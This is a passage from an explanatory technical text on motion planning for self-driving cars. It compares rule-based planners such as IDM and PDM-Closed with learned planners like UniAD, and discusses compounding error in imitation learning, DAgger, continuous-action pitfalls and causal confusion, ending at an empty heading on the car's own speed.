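The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) also depends on traffic staying in its lane. Treiber and colleagues restricted their model to a single lane, so it has no term for a car in the next one. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and another car, at the same speed, is 8 metres ahead in the next lane. IDM accelerates at 0.8 m/s² while the software treats the ego vehicle's lane as empty, but brakes at 3.7 m/s² once the software treats the other car as the vehicle ahead. The formula gives an exact acceleration in both cases, but the software must decide separately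 when to switch, and in unpredictable traffic that decision may matter more than the formula.

IDM does not steer either. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues turned it into a complete planner, described in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. A search through the map finds a sequence of lanes along the route, the car follows their centreline, and IDM sets its speed. The planner handles a red light by placing an imaginary stationary obstacle at the junction.

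### PDM-Closed, step by step

When Dauner and colleagues tuned this planner, they found that any single target speed made it either too aggressive in some scenes or too slow in others. Their solution, PDM-Closed, runs IDM many times with different settings and picks the best result. An early hybrid version won the 2023 planning competition on nuPlan. The planner repeats seven steps:

1. It searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
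2. It forecasts other actors for the next eight seconds by extending their present speed and direction in a straight line. To limit the computation, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects.
3. It generates fifteen proposals, combining five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three positions (on the centreline, or one metre to either side). IDM calculates the speed along each proposal for four seconds.
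4. It simulates how the car's controller would carry out each proposal, since a real car does not follow a planned line exactly.
5. It scores the simulated results.
6. It selects the proposal with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds.
7. If that proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes as hard as in an emergency instead.

The score has two parts. The first multiplies factors for leaving the road, driving against traffic and causing a collision, so a proposal that causes a collision with a cyclist scores zero overall. The second is a weighted average in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5 and comfort has a weight of 2. Time to collision is scored pass or fail, and a proposal fails if the car would come within 0.95 seconds of hitting something, assuming everyone kept their present speed and direction.

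On the street with the delivery van and the cyclist, a fast proposal might make the most progress but fail the time-to-collision check, for a score of (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A slower proposal that makes 60% as much progress and passes the check scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83, so the planner chooses it. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can trace it to a specific weight.

But the planner can only choose among its fifteen proposals, none of which moves more than a metre from the centreline. If the van blocks most of the lane, every proposal either stops behind it or hits it. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes this fixed layout as a design limit and presents another rule-based planner that replans its route as it drives. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) compared hand-written planners across 59 families of nuPlan scenarios. PDM-Closed was strongest in most scenes with junctions, turns and traffic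 lights. In scenes with sideways manoeuvres or static obstacles, a version of IDM with a lane-changing rule was more competitive.

The emergency brake cannot make up for a wrong forecast, because it relies on the same straight-line forecasts as the rest of the planner. PDM-Closed does well on nuPlan partly because its scoring closely resembles the way nuPlan awards points.

### A braking rule on learned perception

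In nuPlan, PDM-Closed receives the positions of other actors and a detailed map from the simulator. Researchers call this privileged input because a car on the road must rely on its own perception. Exact calculation might be of little use when the inputs are noisy.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested a very simple rule on the detections of UniAD, the end-to-end model in Look's experiments. The rule keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes if an object enters a corridor that extends two metres to each side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds. The researchers used a neural renderer to produce new camera images of 14 recorded street scenes, and placed another vehicle so that a collision would follow in about four seconds if nobody reacted. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

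With a stationary vehicle in the lane, the braking rule crashed in 9.6% of runs. UniAD's network crashed in 87.8% when it planned alone, and in 34.8% when a hand-written optimiser then moved the planned path away from occupied space. UniAD detected at least 97% of these vehicles at distances of 5 to 25 metres, so perception was not the main problem. The network often planned a path through a vehicle it had detected.

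The braking rule crashed in every scenario with an oncoming or crossing vehicle. The oncoming vehicles had drifted into the ego vehicle's lane, so only steering could avoid them, and the rule never steers. Braking could have avoided the crossing vehicles, but they probably entered the corridor too late for the rule to brake in time. UniAD with its optimiser crashed in 92.4% of the oncoming scenarios and 78.8% of the crossing ones.

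The rule scored higher than UniAD overall, at 2.65 out of 5 against 1.84, because it reduced the speed of impact. It had no such advantage over VAD, another end-to-end model. VAD with a similar optimiser crashed in 50.7% of all runs, while the braking rule using VAD's detections crashed in 68.7%. The two-line rule therefore did very well in the one situation it described but poorly in the others. The experiment did not test a complete hand-written planner, able to steer as well as brake, on the same detections.

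### Textbook methods for finding a path and a speed

Look built sixteen such planners from methods in standard textbooks. Each combines one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of deciding how to drive along it.

The simplest path is a reference line. Without a map, the planner draws a fan of curves from the car, keeps those that turn as the navigation command requires, and picks the one that stays on the visible road longest. This line ignores obstacles. A* (pronounced "A star") divides the road into half-metre squares, blocks those that are off the road or too close to a stationary object, and searches the rest for the route with the lowest total penalty. Its route may have corners that no car can take. Hybrid A* avoids this by joining short arcs within the car's turning ability, and it checks the car's full outline against obstacles. RRT* connects randomly chosen points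 into a tree of paths and keeps changing the connections to shorten them. Because the points are random, RRT* can return different paths for the same scene even though it is hand-written, unless engineers fix the sequence of random numbers.

The second stage adds timing and can deviate slightly from the path. A lattice planner generates many smooth curves that end at different sideways positions and speeds, then returns the collision-free curve with the lowest cost. An optimisation planner adjusts the steering and acceleration over three seconds until the cost stops falling. It can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, so Look's version starts from several initial guesses. A distance–time search keeps the path fixed and decides how far along it the car should be at each moment. It blocks the combinations of place and time that another actor will occupy, so the car follows, yields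 or passes first. The dynamic window approach considers only the speeds and turning rates the car can reach in the next half second and discards any that would leave the car unable to stop before an obstacle.

These planners send the path around stationary objects and leave moving ones to the second stage. A stopped car is difficult to handle because it may be parked or just waiting at a light. The rule for this case is a guess about the driver's intentions based on the car's position. If the car is centred in the ego vehicle's lane and aligned with it, Look's planners treat it as possibly waiting and do not route the path around it.

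### Replacing the planner inside UniAD

Look's main closed-loop experiment used the HUGSIM simulator (*HUGSIM*, 2024). It rebuilds recorded streets as millions of small coloured blobs and can render camera images from positions the recording car never visited. UniAD plans from those images, and the simulator renders new ones each time the car moves.

The simulator also inserts cars that were not in the recording. Some stand still or drive normally, and others attack the ego vehicle. To steer an attacking car, the software predicts the ego vehicle's path from its present motion and selects the feasible path that comes closest to it, repeating this as the scene develops. *PlanWAM* (2026) counts 436 public scenarios: 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme. Look's easy scenarios contain no inserted cars, while most of the extreme ones contain attacking cars.

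Each run receives an HD-Score from 0 to 100. The simulator scores the planner at every moment on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, averages these scores over the run, and multiplies the average by the fraction of the route completed. A run ends at the first collision, so a planner that crashes early loses nearly all the points. In one scenario with a stationary car 20 metres ahead, UniAD's planner hits the car after four seconds and scores 1, while the best textbook planner passes it on the left and scores 99.

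Look replaced only UniAD's final plan, using textbook planners that used no detailed map. It copied their settings from a different benchmark and did not tune them on HUGSIM. UniAD's own plan included the output of a hand-written collision optimiser, so the experiment compares fully hand-written planners with a learned planner that has a hand-written correction.

UniAD's planner scored 32.0, almost the same as the 32.1 in an independent evaluation. The textbook planners scored as follows:

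| Path | Lattice | Optimisation | Distance–time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower, so writing a planner by hand was no advantage in itself. The distance–time search did worst because its settings made it barely accelerate, and it covered little of the route.

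Hybrid A* with optimisation gained 9.7 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of 1.4. This was the best of sixteen results, and picking the best exaggerates the gain somewhat. But RRT* with optimisation gained 9.0 points, so the large gain was probably not due to chance in a single combination.

Look acknowledges that its standard errors treat the scenarios as independent, although many are variations on the same street. HUGSIM has a little over 70 scenes. If results for all the scenarios from one scene rose and fell together, the standard error would be about two and a half times as large, or roughly 3.5 points. The 9.7-point gain would still be statistically significant, but the smaller gains of two to four points would not, so "nine of sixteen" is much weaker evidence than the result for the best two planners.

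### Which crashes the planner caused

The gain of hybrid A* with optimisation varied with what the inserted car was doing:

| Inserted car | Gain ± standard error | Hybrid A* with optimisation | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
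| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. This agrees with the earlier result for the simple braking rule. The textbook planner also did clearly better against oncoming cars, where the braking rule had always crashed. It did so because it can steer and because it compares its own position with the other car's forecast position at each moment. The two studies use different scenarios, so their crash figures are not directly comparable.

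UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those scenarios. Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner, since the textbook planner finished using the same perception network. This is reasonable for the group as a whole but less certain for any single crash. Once the two planners choose different speeds or paths, the cameras show different views and UniAD may detect different things. A slower car may also arrive after a crossing vehicle has gone.

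In another 131 of the 182, both planners hit a car. Perception may have missed the car, the forecast may have been wrong, or both planners may have chosen badly. Some collisions may also have been unavoidable. Look did not run the planners with the simulator's true positions, which would have helped to separate these causes. The experiment therefore attributes 17% of UniAD's collisions with cars to its planner and leaves most of the rest unexplained.

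### Whether caution explains the gain

A planner can avoid collisions by driving slowly, and HUGSIM penalizes slow driving little. Its score increases with the share of the route completed, with no deduction for taking longer, and a run may last about 100 seconds. All sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. For the others, slower driving may account for much of the reduction in collisions.

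The best planner also starts slowly. Every run begins at 1 m/s, and one second later the textbook planner has reached 2.2 m/s on average and UniAD's planner 3.5 m/s. UniAD's planner crashed within the first four seconds in 125 runs, and the textbook planner did so in 70.

The textbook planner's slower driving does not seem to explain the whole gain. Look grouped the scenarios by the difference in speed over those four seconds and found a smaller gain where the textbook planner was much slower. It gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was more than 1.5 m/s slower, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s.

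This is good evidence that caution is not the only explanation, but it does not measure how much caution contributed. Each planner's speed results from how it responded to the scene, so the two groups may contain different kinds of scenario. For example, UniAD's planner sometimes accelerates away from an attacking car, which would put a scenario where a gain was unlikely in the group with a large speed difference. A more direct test would be to rerun the scenarios with UniAD's planner limited to the textbook planner's speed.

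### Where exact calculation stops helping

Against cars that steered at the ego vehicle, the textbook planner scored 12.9 and UniAD's planner 13.9. The difference of −1.0 ± 2.8 is compatible with a modest gain or loss for the textbook planner, but not with a gain close to the one it made with stationary cars.

This is the model error described earlier. The planner calculated correctly from forecasts that missed the turn, so a finer grid or a better optimiser would not reduce the error. The result of each encounter depended largely on timing. In the textbook planner's largest losses, the car driven by UniAD's faster planner had already passed when the attacking car arrived, while the car driven by the slower textbook planner was still in its way.

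The hand-written planner did best where a simple forecast of the other car's motion was accurate. Even a crude forecast is right for a stationary car, because the car will be in the same place two seconds later. An oncoming car that holds its course is nearly as easy to predict.

The description of the road can be wrong too. The textbook planner left the route in turns more often than UniAD's planner did, because it relied on UniAD's estimate of where the road was, which often missed the branch the car was supposed to take. A detailed map would probably prevent many of these errors, but it would not show what other drivers are about to do.

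### How far the result carries

Look tested only one end-to-end model on learned perception, UniAD, which dates from 2023. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, compared with 41.8 for the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA does not share UniAD's perception, so its higher score does not show that its planning is better. But given that score, Look's result does not show that hand-written planners generally outperform current learned ones.

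HUGSIM inserts only cars. Its reconstruction method assumes rigid objects, which suits vehicles better than pedestrians. A person can also stop or change direction much faster than a car, so the gains against cars are weak evidence of how a planner would handle a child stepping out from behind a van. The score also mostly measures the points a planner proposes rather than the motion the car carries out.

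The most awkward limitation is that HUGSIM has no penalty for using the oncoming lane, so a planner can get full marks even if it passes a standing car on the wrong side of the road. In Look's results on nuPlan, which does penalise this, the optimisation planner scored 86.6 when it followed the mapped route and 81.6 when it followed a path from hybrid A*. Look found that the hybrid A* paths cut corners through the oncoming lane. Some of the best planner's gain on HUGSIM may therefore come from manoeuvres that would be illegal or dangerous on a real street. Rescoring the same runs with a penalty for driving on the wrong side would show how much.

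## How a learned policy approximates driving, and how its errors grow

A learned planner's approximation error begins with how engineers fit its network. They minimise a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded ones, averaged over all training examples.

An average weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs. Suppose another car swerves in one scene out of 10,000, and the network coasts there when it should brake at 4 m/s². With squared error, that scene adds 16/10,000, or 0.0016, to the average. Reducing the error in all ordinary scenes from 0.05 to 0.03 m/s², which no passenger would notice, lowers the average by the same amount. This improvement counts as much in training as braking correctly for the swerving car, although only the braking might prevent a crash. Engineers can give rare scenes extra weight, but only if the recordings contain them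 and somebody has recognised that they matter.

### Two right answers

Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, and all of them leave a gap of 1.5 metres. The van and the cars are each 2 metres wide, so the centre of each passing car is 3.5 metres to the left or right of the van's centre.

A network that copies the left-hand path matches half the drivers exactly and is 7 metres away from the other half, so its average squared error is 24.5. A path straight into the van is 3.5 metres away from every driver, so its average squared error is 12.25, the lowest of any path. If 60% of the drivers went left, the path with the lowest error would move 0.7 metres to the left and still hit the van.

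Dauner and colleagues instead used absolute error for their learned planner. With an even split between drivers, every path between the two human ones has the same average absolute error, including the path into the van. With a 60/40 split, the majority's path has the lowest average error. The problem arises only where the inputs don't show which way a driver would go. If everyone who went right did so because of a cyclist on the left, a network that receives the cyclist's position can learn both responses.

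Several kinds of model can represent more than one option. A mixture model outputs a few paths with a probability for each. The network in *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores every path in a fixed library of 4,096 four-second paths. Other planners divide a path into short standard movements, called motion tokens, and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a plausible path remains. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes one such model, Diffusion Planner, as able to represent several modes of driving.

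In Gong and colleagues' comparison on Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult nuPlan scenarios, Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 out of 100 and PLUTO, an imitation planner without diffusion, scored 70.0. The planners also differ in architecture and training, so the gap does not measure the benefit of representing several options.

The car can still follow only one path. The probabilities reflect how often drivers made each manoeuvre, not how safe it was, so an emergency manoeuvre that is rare in the recordings gets a probability near zero even when it is necessary. If left is slightly more probable in one replanning cycle and right in the next, a planner that always takes the more probable option will steer back and forth and may end up heading for the van after all. With a fixed library, the right path may also lie between two entries.

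### Sharp decisions

The correct action can change abruptly. At 12 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 18 metres to stop. If the car is farther than that from the stop line when the light turns amber, it should brake. If it is nearer, it should clear the junction, perhaps accelerating at 1 m/s². The correct acceleration therefore jumps from −4 to +1 m/s² as the distance falls below 18 metres.

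Suppose the correct output switches between braking at 4 m/s² and accelerating at 1 m/s² at 18 metres from the stop line. A network whose output can change by at most 1 m/s² per metre needs at least 5 metres to make that switch, and its output is wrong throughout that band. If the band is centred on the switch, the network brakes at 1.5 m/s² at 18 metres. A car travelling at 12 m/s that held this braking would cross the stop line at 9.5 m/s, so it would neither stop nor clear the junction quickly.

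This barely affects the average loss. If the training examples are spread evenly over the last 100 metres, the average error is about 0.06 m/s², while the largest is 2.5 m/s². The output of a larger or longer-trained network can change more steeply, which narrows the band. But the network then becomes as sensitive as the exact rule to small errors in the measured distance, which can flip the decision.

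A planner that scores separate options avoids the useless middle value, because the highest-scoring option can switch suddenly even when the scores change gradually. It may still switch in the wrong place, and volatile traffic contains many boundaries where the correct action changes suddenly, such as the one between a car drifting within its lane and a car cutting in. In the earlier example with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), reclassifying the car from drifting to cutting in was enough to turn gentle acceleration into hard braking.

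### Copying an exact controller

Imitation is simplest to analyse when the expert is an algorithm. Model predictive control computes the best steering and acceleration for the next few seconds within fixed limits, carries out the first part of that plan, and repeats the calculation. Because this can be slow, engineers sometimes train a network to reproduce its outputs. The correct output is then known exactly, and engineers can generate as many examples as they have time to compute.

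The network will still almost never give exactly the right answer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers the easy task of learning a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. The typical error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the probability of an exact match stays at zero however large n is.

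A tiny error is usually harmless, but the best plan often lies right on a limit. If the controller must leave a cyclist at least one metre, and a wider gap takes more time, it will plan to leave exactly one metre. A network whose errors fall equally on both sides will break the limit in about half of these cases. Engineers can add a margin by training the network on a controller with a limit of 1.05 metres. This works if the network's largest error is below 5 centimetres, which can't be determined from the average loss.

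### How PDM-Open leaves the road

These errors matter more once the network is driving, because each output changes the next input. PDM-Open, the small learned planner that Dauner and colleagues built to compare with their rule-based PDM-Closed, shows this effect. It receives the centreline of the route, sampled every metre for 120 metres, and the ego vehicle's positions, speeds and accelerations over the past two seconds. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units turns these into 16 points covering the next eight seconds. The training set had about 177,000 recorded scenes.

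In one scenario, PDM-Open's plans run along the lane that the human driver chose. But after half a second of simulated driving, the planner is extending its own small errors into the future, and the car eventually leaves the road. The past motion it received in training always came from a human driver who was in the right place, whereas the past motion it receives in use contains its own drift, which the network can process as intended movement.

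Past motion cannot fully explain PDM-Open's low driving score. When other actors repeat their recorded movements, PDM-Open scores 50 out of 100 with past motion and only 53 without it, while the IDM planner scores 76. PDM-Open also has no information about other actors and cannot avoid them, so its low score does not measure drift alone.

How far a car drifts depends on whether its planner corrects or enlarges earlier errors. Suppose a planner adds 1 centimetre of sideways error every tenth of a second. If its steering also removes a tenth of the accumulated error at each step, the drift levels off near 10 centimetres. If it removes none, the car is 1.5 metres out of position after 15 seconds. If each step enlarges the existing error by 5%, the car is a metre out of position in less than four seconds. Measuring the 1-centimetre error on recorded drives does not distinguish these cases.

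### The quadratic bound

Researchers call this growth compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that limits how bad it can get:

J(learned policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive and T is the number of steps. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Each step's cost must be between 0 and 1.

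A 15-second drive with ten decisions per second has T = 150 steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is Tε, or 0.15, as long as mistakes do not lead to further mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake is about 14%. But the bound, T²ε, allows as much extra loss as 22.5 steps that each go as badly as possible.

The gap arises because ε is an average over the drive. If all the error fell on the first step, the chance of a mistake there would be 15%. If the car never recovered from that mistake, it would incur the full cost at each of the 150 steps, so the expected cost would be 0.15 × 150 = 22.5. If the chance of a mistake were spread evenly over the drive and the car still never recovered, the expected cost would be about 11. Ross and colleagues point out that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so no better general bound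 exists under these assumptions.

The assumption that a policy cannot recover from an error is too pessimistic for most lane keeping, because a car 10 centimetres out of position can steer back. It is more realistic in volatile traffic, where braking half a second late for a swerving car may leave no way to avoid a collision.

Applying the bound to driving also requires a definition of a mistake. A network's steering angle almost never matches the human driver's exactly, so if every difference counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Counting only differences above some tolerance solves this, but leaves out the small errors that build up into a drift like PDM-Open's.

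### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples in the situations the learned policy itself gets into. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's drives. They then let it drive, sometimes with the expert taking some of the actions, and ask the expert for the right action in each situation that came up. They add these answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best on a validation set.

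The corresponding bound is

J(learned policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the average error of the best available policy over all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is five steps' worth of cost, uTε in the example is 0.75 instead of 22.5, although the formula also adds a constant of unstated size. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u is 150 and the advantage disappears.

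DAgger's guarantee is therefore strongest where an expert could easily recover, as in routine lane keeping, and weakest when another car has just cut in. Its ε may also be larger than the one in the quadratic bound, because the same network has to fit good driving and recoveries from bad driving. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere from a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss generally has many low points as its weights vary. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to u times T, which would be hundreds in this example.

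Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and in *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger is harder to use in real traffic because someone has to identify the right action in thousands of situations that no human driver got into. Gong and colleagues consider this often prohibitively expensive on a large scale. An unfinished policy also has to practice in simulation, because its mistakes would be dangerous on a street.

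### When the length of the drive stops mattering

Quadratic growth is not inherent in plain imitation, which researchers call behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Under their conditions, the learned policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

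8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward for a drive, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recorded drives, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the drive does not appear in the guarantee.

The proof compares whole drives instead of single steps. Until the learned policy first departs from the expert's choices, both go through the same situations, so the probability that a departure ever happens is the same whichever of them is driving. After a departure, the policy can lose at most R. If the reward depends only on whether the drive ends in a crash, R is 1, and a 14% chance of departing raises the probability of a crash by at most 0.14. If every step earns its own reward, R and the possible loss grow with T, but only linearly.

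Driving easily meets one condition, since the same network makes the decision at every step, but it does not meet the condition that the set of policies include the expert. A human driver may react to a sound or a pedestrian's expression that is missing from the planner's input. If even the best available policy differs from the expert in some fixed share of steps, the usual guarantee again multiplies that share by the length of the drive. Foster and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that some available policy produces whole drives with almost the same distribution as the expert's.

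The formula also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, but recorded drivers vary, as in the van example. With a variable expert, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so in the worst case halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².

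The bound is too loose for estimating how much data a car needs. A network with a million 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the formula requires about nine billion recorded drives to limit the loss to 1% of R. Networks learn from far less, so the result is useful mainly for showing how error scales with the length of a drive.

Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. The imitator's loss did not grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, and it grew only mildly in a simple racing environment with obstacles. But the experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so the set of policies it could learn included the expert by design. There is no comparable guarantee when the expert is a human.

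### When actions are continuous

The argument about whole drives depends on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is possible with a few buttons on a game controller, but Simchowitz and colleagues' result on learning a curve shows that it can be impossible with a steering angle. They also prove that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves.

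The paper's main theorem concerns smooth policies that are deterministic or whose randomness is the same in every situation. For some problems, training can reduce the error on the expert's drives to ε, up to a constant factor, but the error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T × ε until it reaches a ceiling. Over 150 steps, the factor 1.05^T is about 1,500. The 1.05 comes from the constructed example and is not an estimate for cars.

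In a simplified version, suppose a deviation x becomes 1.05x plus the policy's correction in one world, and −1.05x plus the correction in another. A correction of −1.05x removes the deviation in the first world but more than doubles its size in the second. If the expert never deviates, nobody can tell from the recordings which world is real. In the full proof, deviations would fade in both worlds if the policy did nothing, but a smooth policy that matches the expert's recorded actions makes them grow in one of the two.

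The theorem assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds, which is only partly true of driving. Engineers know well how their own car reacts to steering, and a conventional controller usually follows the planned path, but they do not know how other drivers will react. Edging forward at a junction may make an oncoming driver slow down or speed up, which resembles the unknown sign in the example. Exponential error growth therefore seems more relevant to interactions than to lane keeping, although the theorem models neither.

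A car also lacks the constructed system's self-correcting behaviour. With the steering wheel held still, a car that points slightly away from its lane keeps moving away. Simchowitz and colleagues prove separately that no imitation method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case for unstable systems, but a car that drifts off in a straight line is not unstable in that sense.

The simulations used the constructed system from the main theorem. As training went on, an ordinary network's error on held-out expert data fell, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better in the long run than any of the trained policies, because the system settles down without help. A diffusion model did better than the ordinary network even though there was only one right action to represent. Action chunking, which means committing to 4 or 8 actions at a time, improved the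 diffusion model further and prevented the exponential growth in error. A car making ten decisions per second takes 0.8 seconds to carry out 8 actions, and at 15 m/s it travels 12 metres in that time without responding to anything new. Chunking could therefore reduce a car's own drift and still make it worse at avoiding a swerving driver.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the error of plain cloning grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if the expert corrects disturbances and the expert's recordings are spread out enough. Human drivers wander a little within their lane, so ordinary recordings cover small deviations, but they contain very few cars that are a metre out of position beside a lorry.

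### Training on disturbed and recovered driving

Engineers can create some of the missing situations by moving the ego vehicle slightly out of position in a recording and training the planner to return to the human driver's path. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios in which other actors repeated their recorded movements. The planner received the ego vehicle's current position and heading but not its speed or past motion.

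| Training data | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 71.9 |
| Car moved out of position | 74.3 |
| Car moved and coordinates recalculated | 86.0 |
| Same, with an artificial recovery path as the target | 81.4 |

Moving the car in the training examples helped little until the researchers recalculated every coordinate relative to its new position. A planner in use always receives the scene in coordinates relative to its own car, so without this step the disturbed examples were unlike any input it would get on the road. The artificial recovery path made the results worse, possibly because it did not resemble human driving.

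Disturbance did not help every planner. One that also received the car's past motion scored 65.8 without the three changes and 65.1 with all of them. Cheng and colleagues think its main weakness was extrapolating from that motion, and disturbing the car's position did not correct this.

Even if a policy copied the human path perfectly, the car would still drift some, because a controller has to follow that path. On the difficult scenarios, the simulator's controller scored 86.0 when following the recorded human paths, while exact tracking of the same paths scored 91.6.

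Nearby vehicles can also add variety to the training data. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* proposes training on their recorded paths as well, since these include more complex manoeuvres than the recording car makes.

Gong and colleagues let their planner drive in simulation to find its particular mistakes, which randomly moving a car does not reproduce. They searched for collisions, departures from the road, near misses and disagreements with the human driver. For a collision or a departure, they went back up to four seconds. At each earlier moment, they used a hand-written scoring rule to search the library of paths for a safe alternative, and discarded the moment if there was none. This resembles DAgger, with the scoring rule in place of the human expert. After each round, they trained the planner on the new corrections and a stored selection of old ones.

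On the difficult scenarios, the score rose from 60.7 to 71.6 after one round and to 83.5 after five. The first round made the planner much more cautious. Its collision score improved from 75.6 to 91.4, but its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. The remaining rounds brought progress back up to 91.8.

The score depended heavily on the quality of the corrections. Pulling the car back towards the human driver's recorded path, without checking whether this was still sensible, raised the score to 67.3 after two rounds, but it fell to 63.6 by the fifth. With checked corrections but no stored examples, the score reached 79.5 and then fell to 76.2, probably because training on new corrections overwrote what the policy had learned earlier.

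However, Gong and colleagues trained and scored the planner on the same scenarios. Further training on the human drives from those scenarios raised the score by only 0.1, so exposure to the recordings does not explain the gain. But the corrections came from a rule that rewards safety, progress and comfort, much as nuPlan's score does, and the planner may have learned which driving scores well under that rule in these 272 scenes. Only a test on scenarios kept out of all five rounds could show how much of the gain carries over to new ones.

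The other road users in these training runs also repeated their recorded movements. The planner learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the method added no new behaviour by other road users.

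## When a policy reacts to the wrong cue

A policy can match recorded drives closely without having learned why the driver acted. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten samples per second, and the driver brakes once, for a pedestrian. A policy that repeats whatever the car did a tenth of a second earlier is wrong at only two of the 600 samples, one when braking starts and one when it ends. A policy that responds to the pedestrian but starts braking 0.3 seconds late is wrong at three, so it scores worse than the policy that ignores the pedestrian.

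On the road, the copying policy never starts braking for anyone. If something else makes it brake for a moment, it keeps braking, because each new input shows a car that is already braking. Tests on recordings don't reveal this fault, just as they didn't reveal PDM-Open's drift, because the past actions in the recordings are the human driver's.

### Causal confusion and copied actions

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same images, but with the dashboard masked out for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that receives the full image can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so if it brakes only when the light is on, it never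 starts braking.

Extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others or never did.

They also cite an experiment in the video game GTA V. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions (±5.7), compared with 3.4 (±2.6) for the other policy. This comparison is only suggestive, because the spreads are wide and compounding error could also make past positions harmful.

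Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured copying more directly in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They trained imitators on two consecutive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then trained a separate network to predict each imitator's next action from its previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task, and imitators with more predictable actions tended to perform worse. Some simulated runners never started moving, much as a car that repeats its previous action would stay stopped after a traffic light turned green.

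Each proposed remedy needs something that ordinary recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues train a network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert. Wen and colleagues remove information about the previous action unless it also helps to predict the next one. This requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to guide the network towards the parts of the scene that matter.

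### The car's own speed

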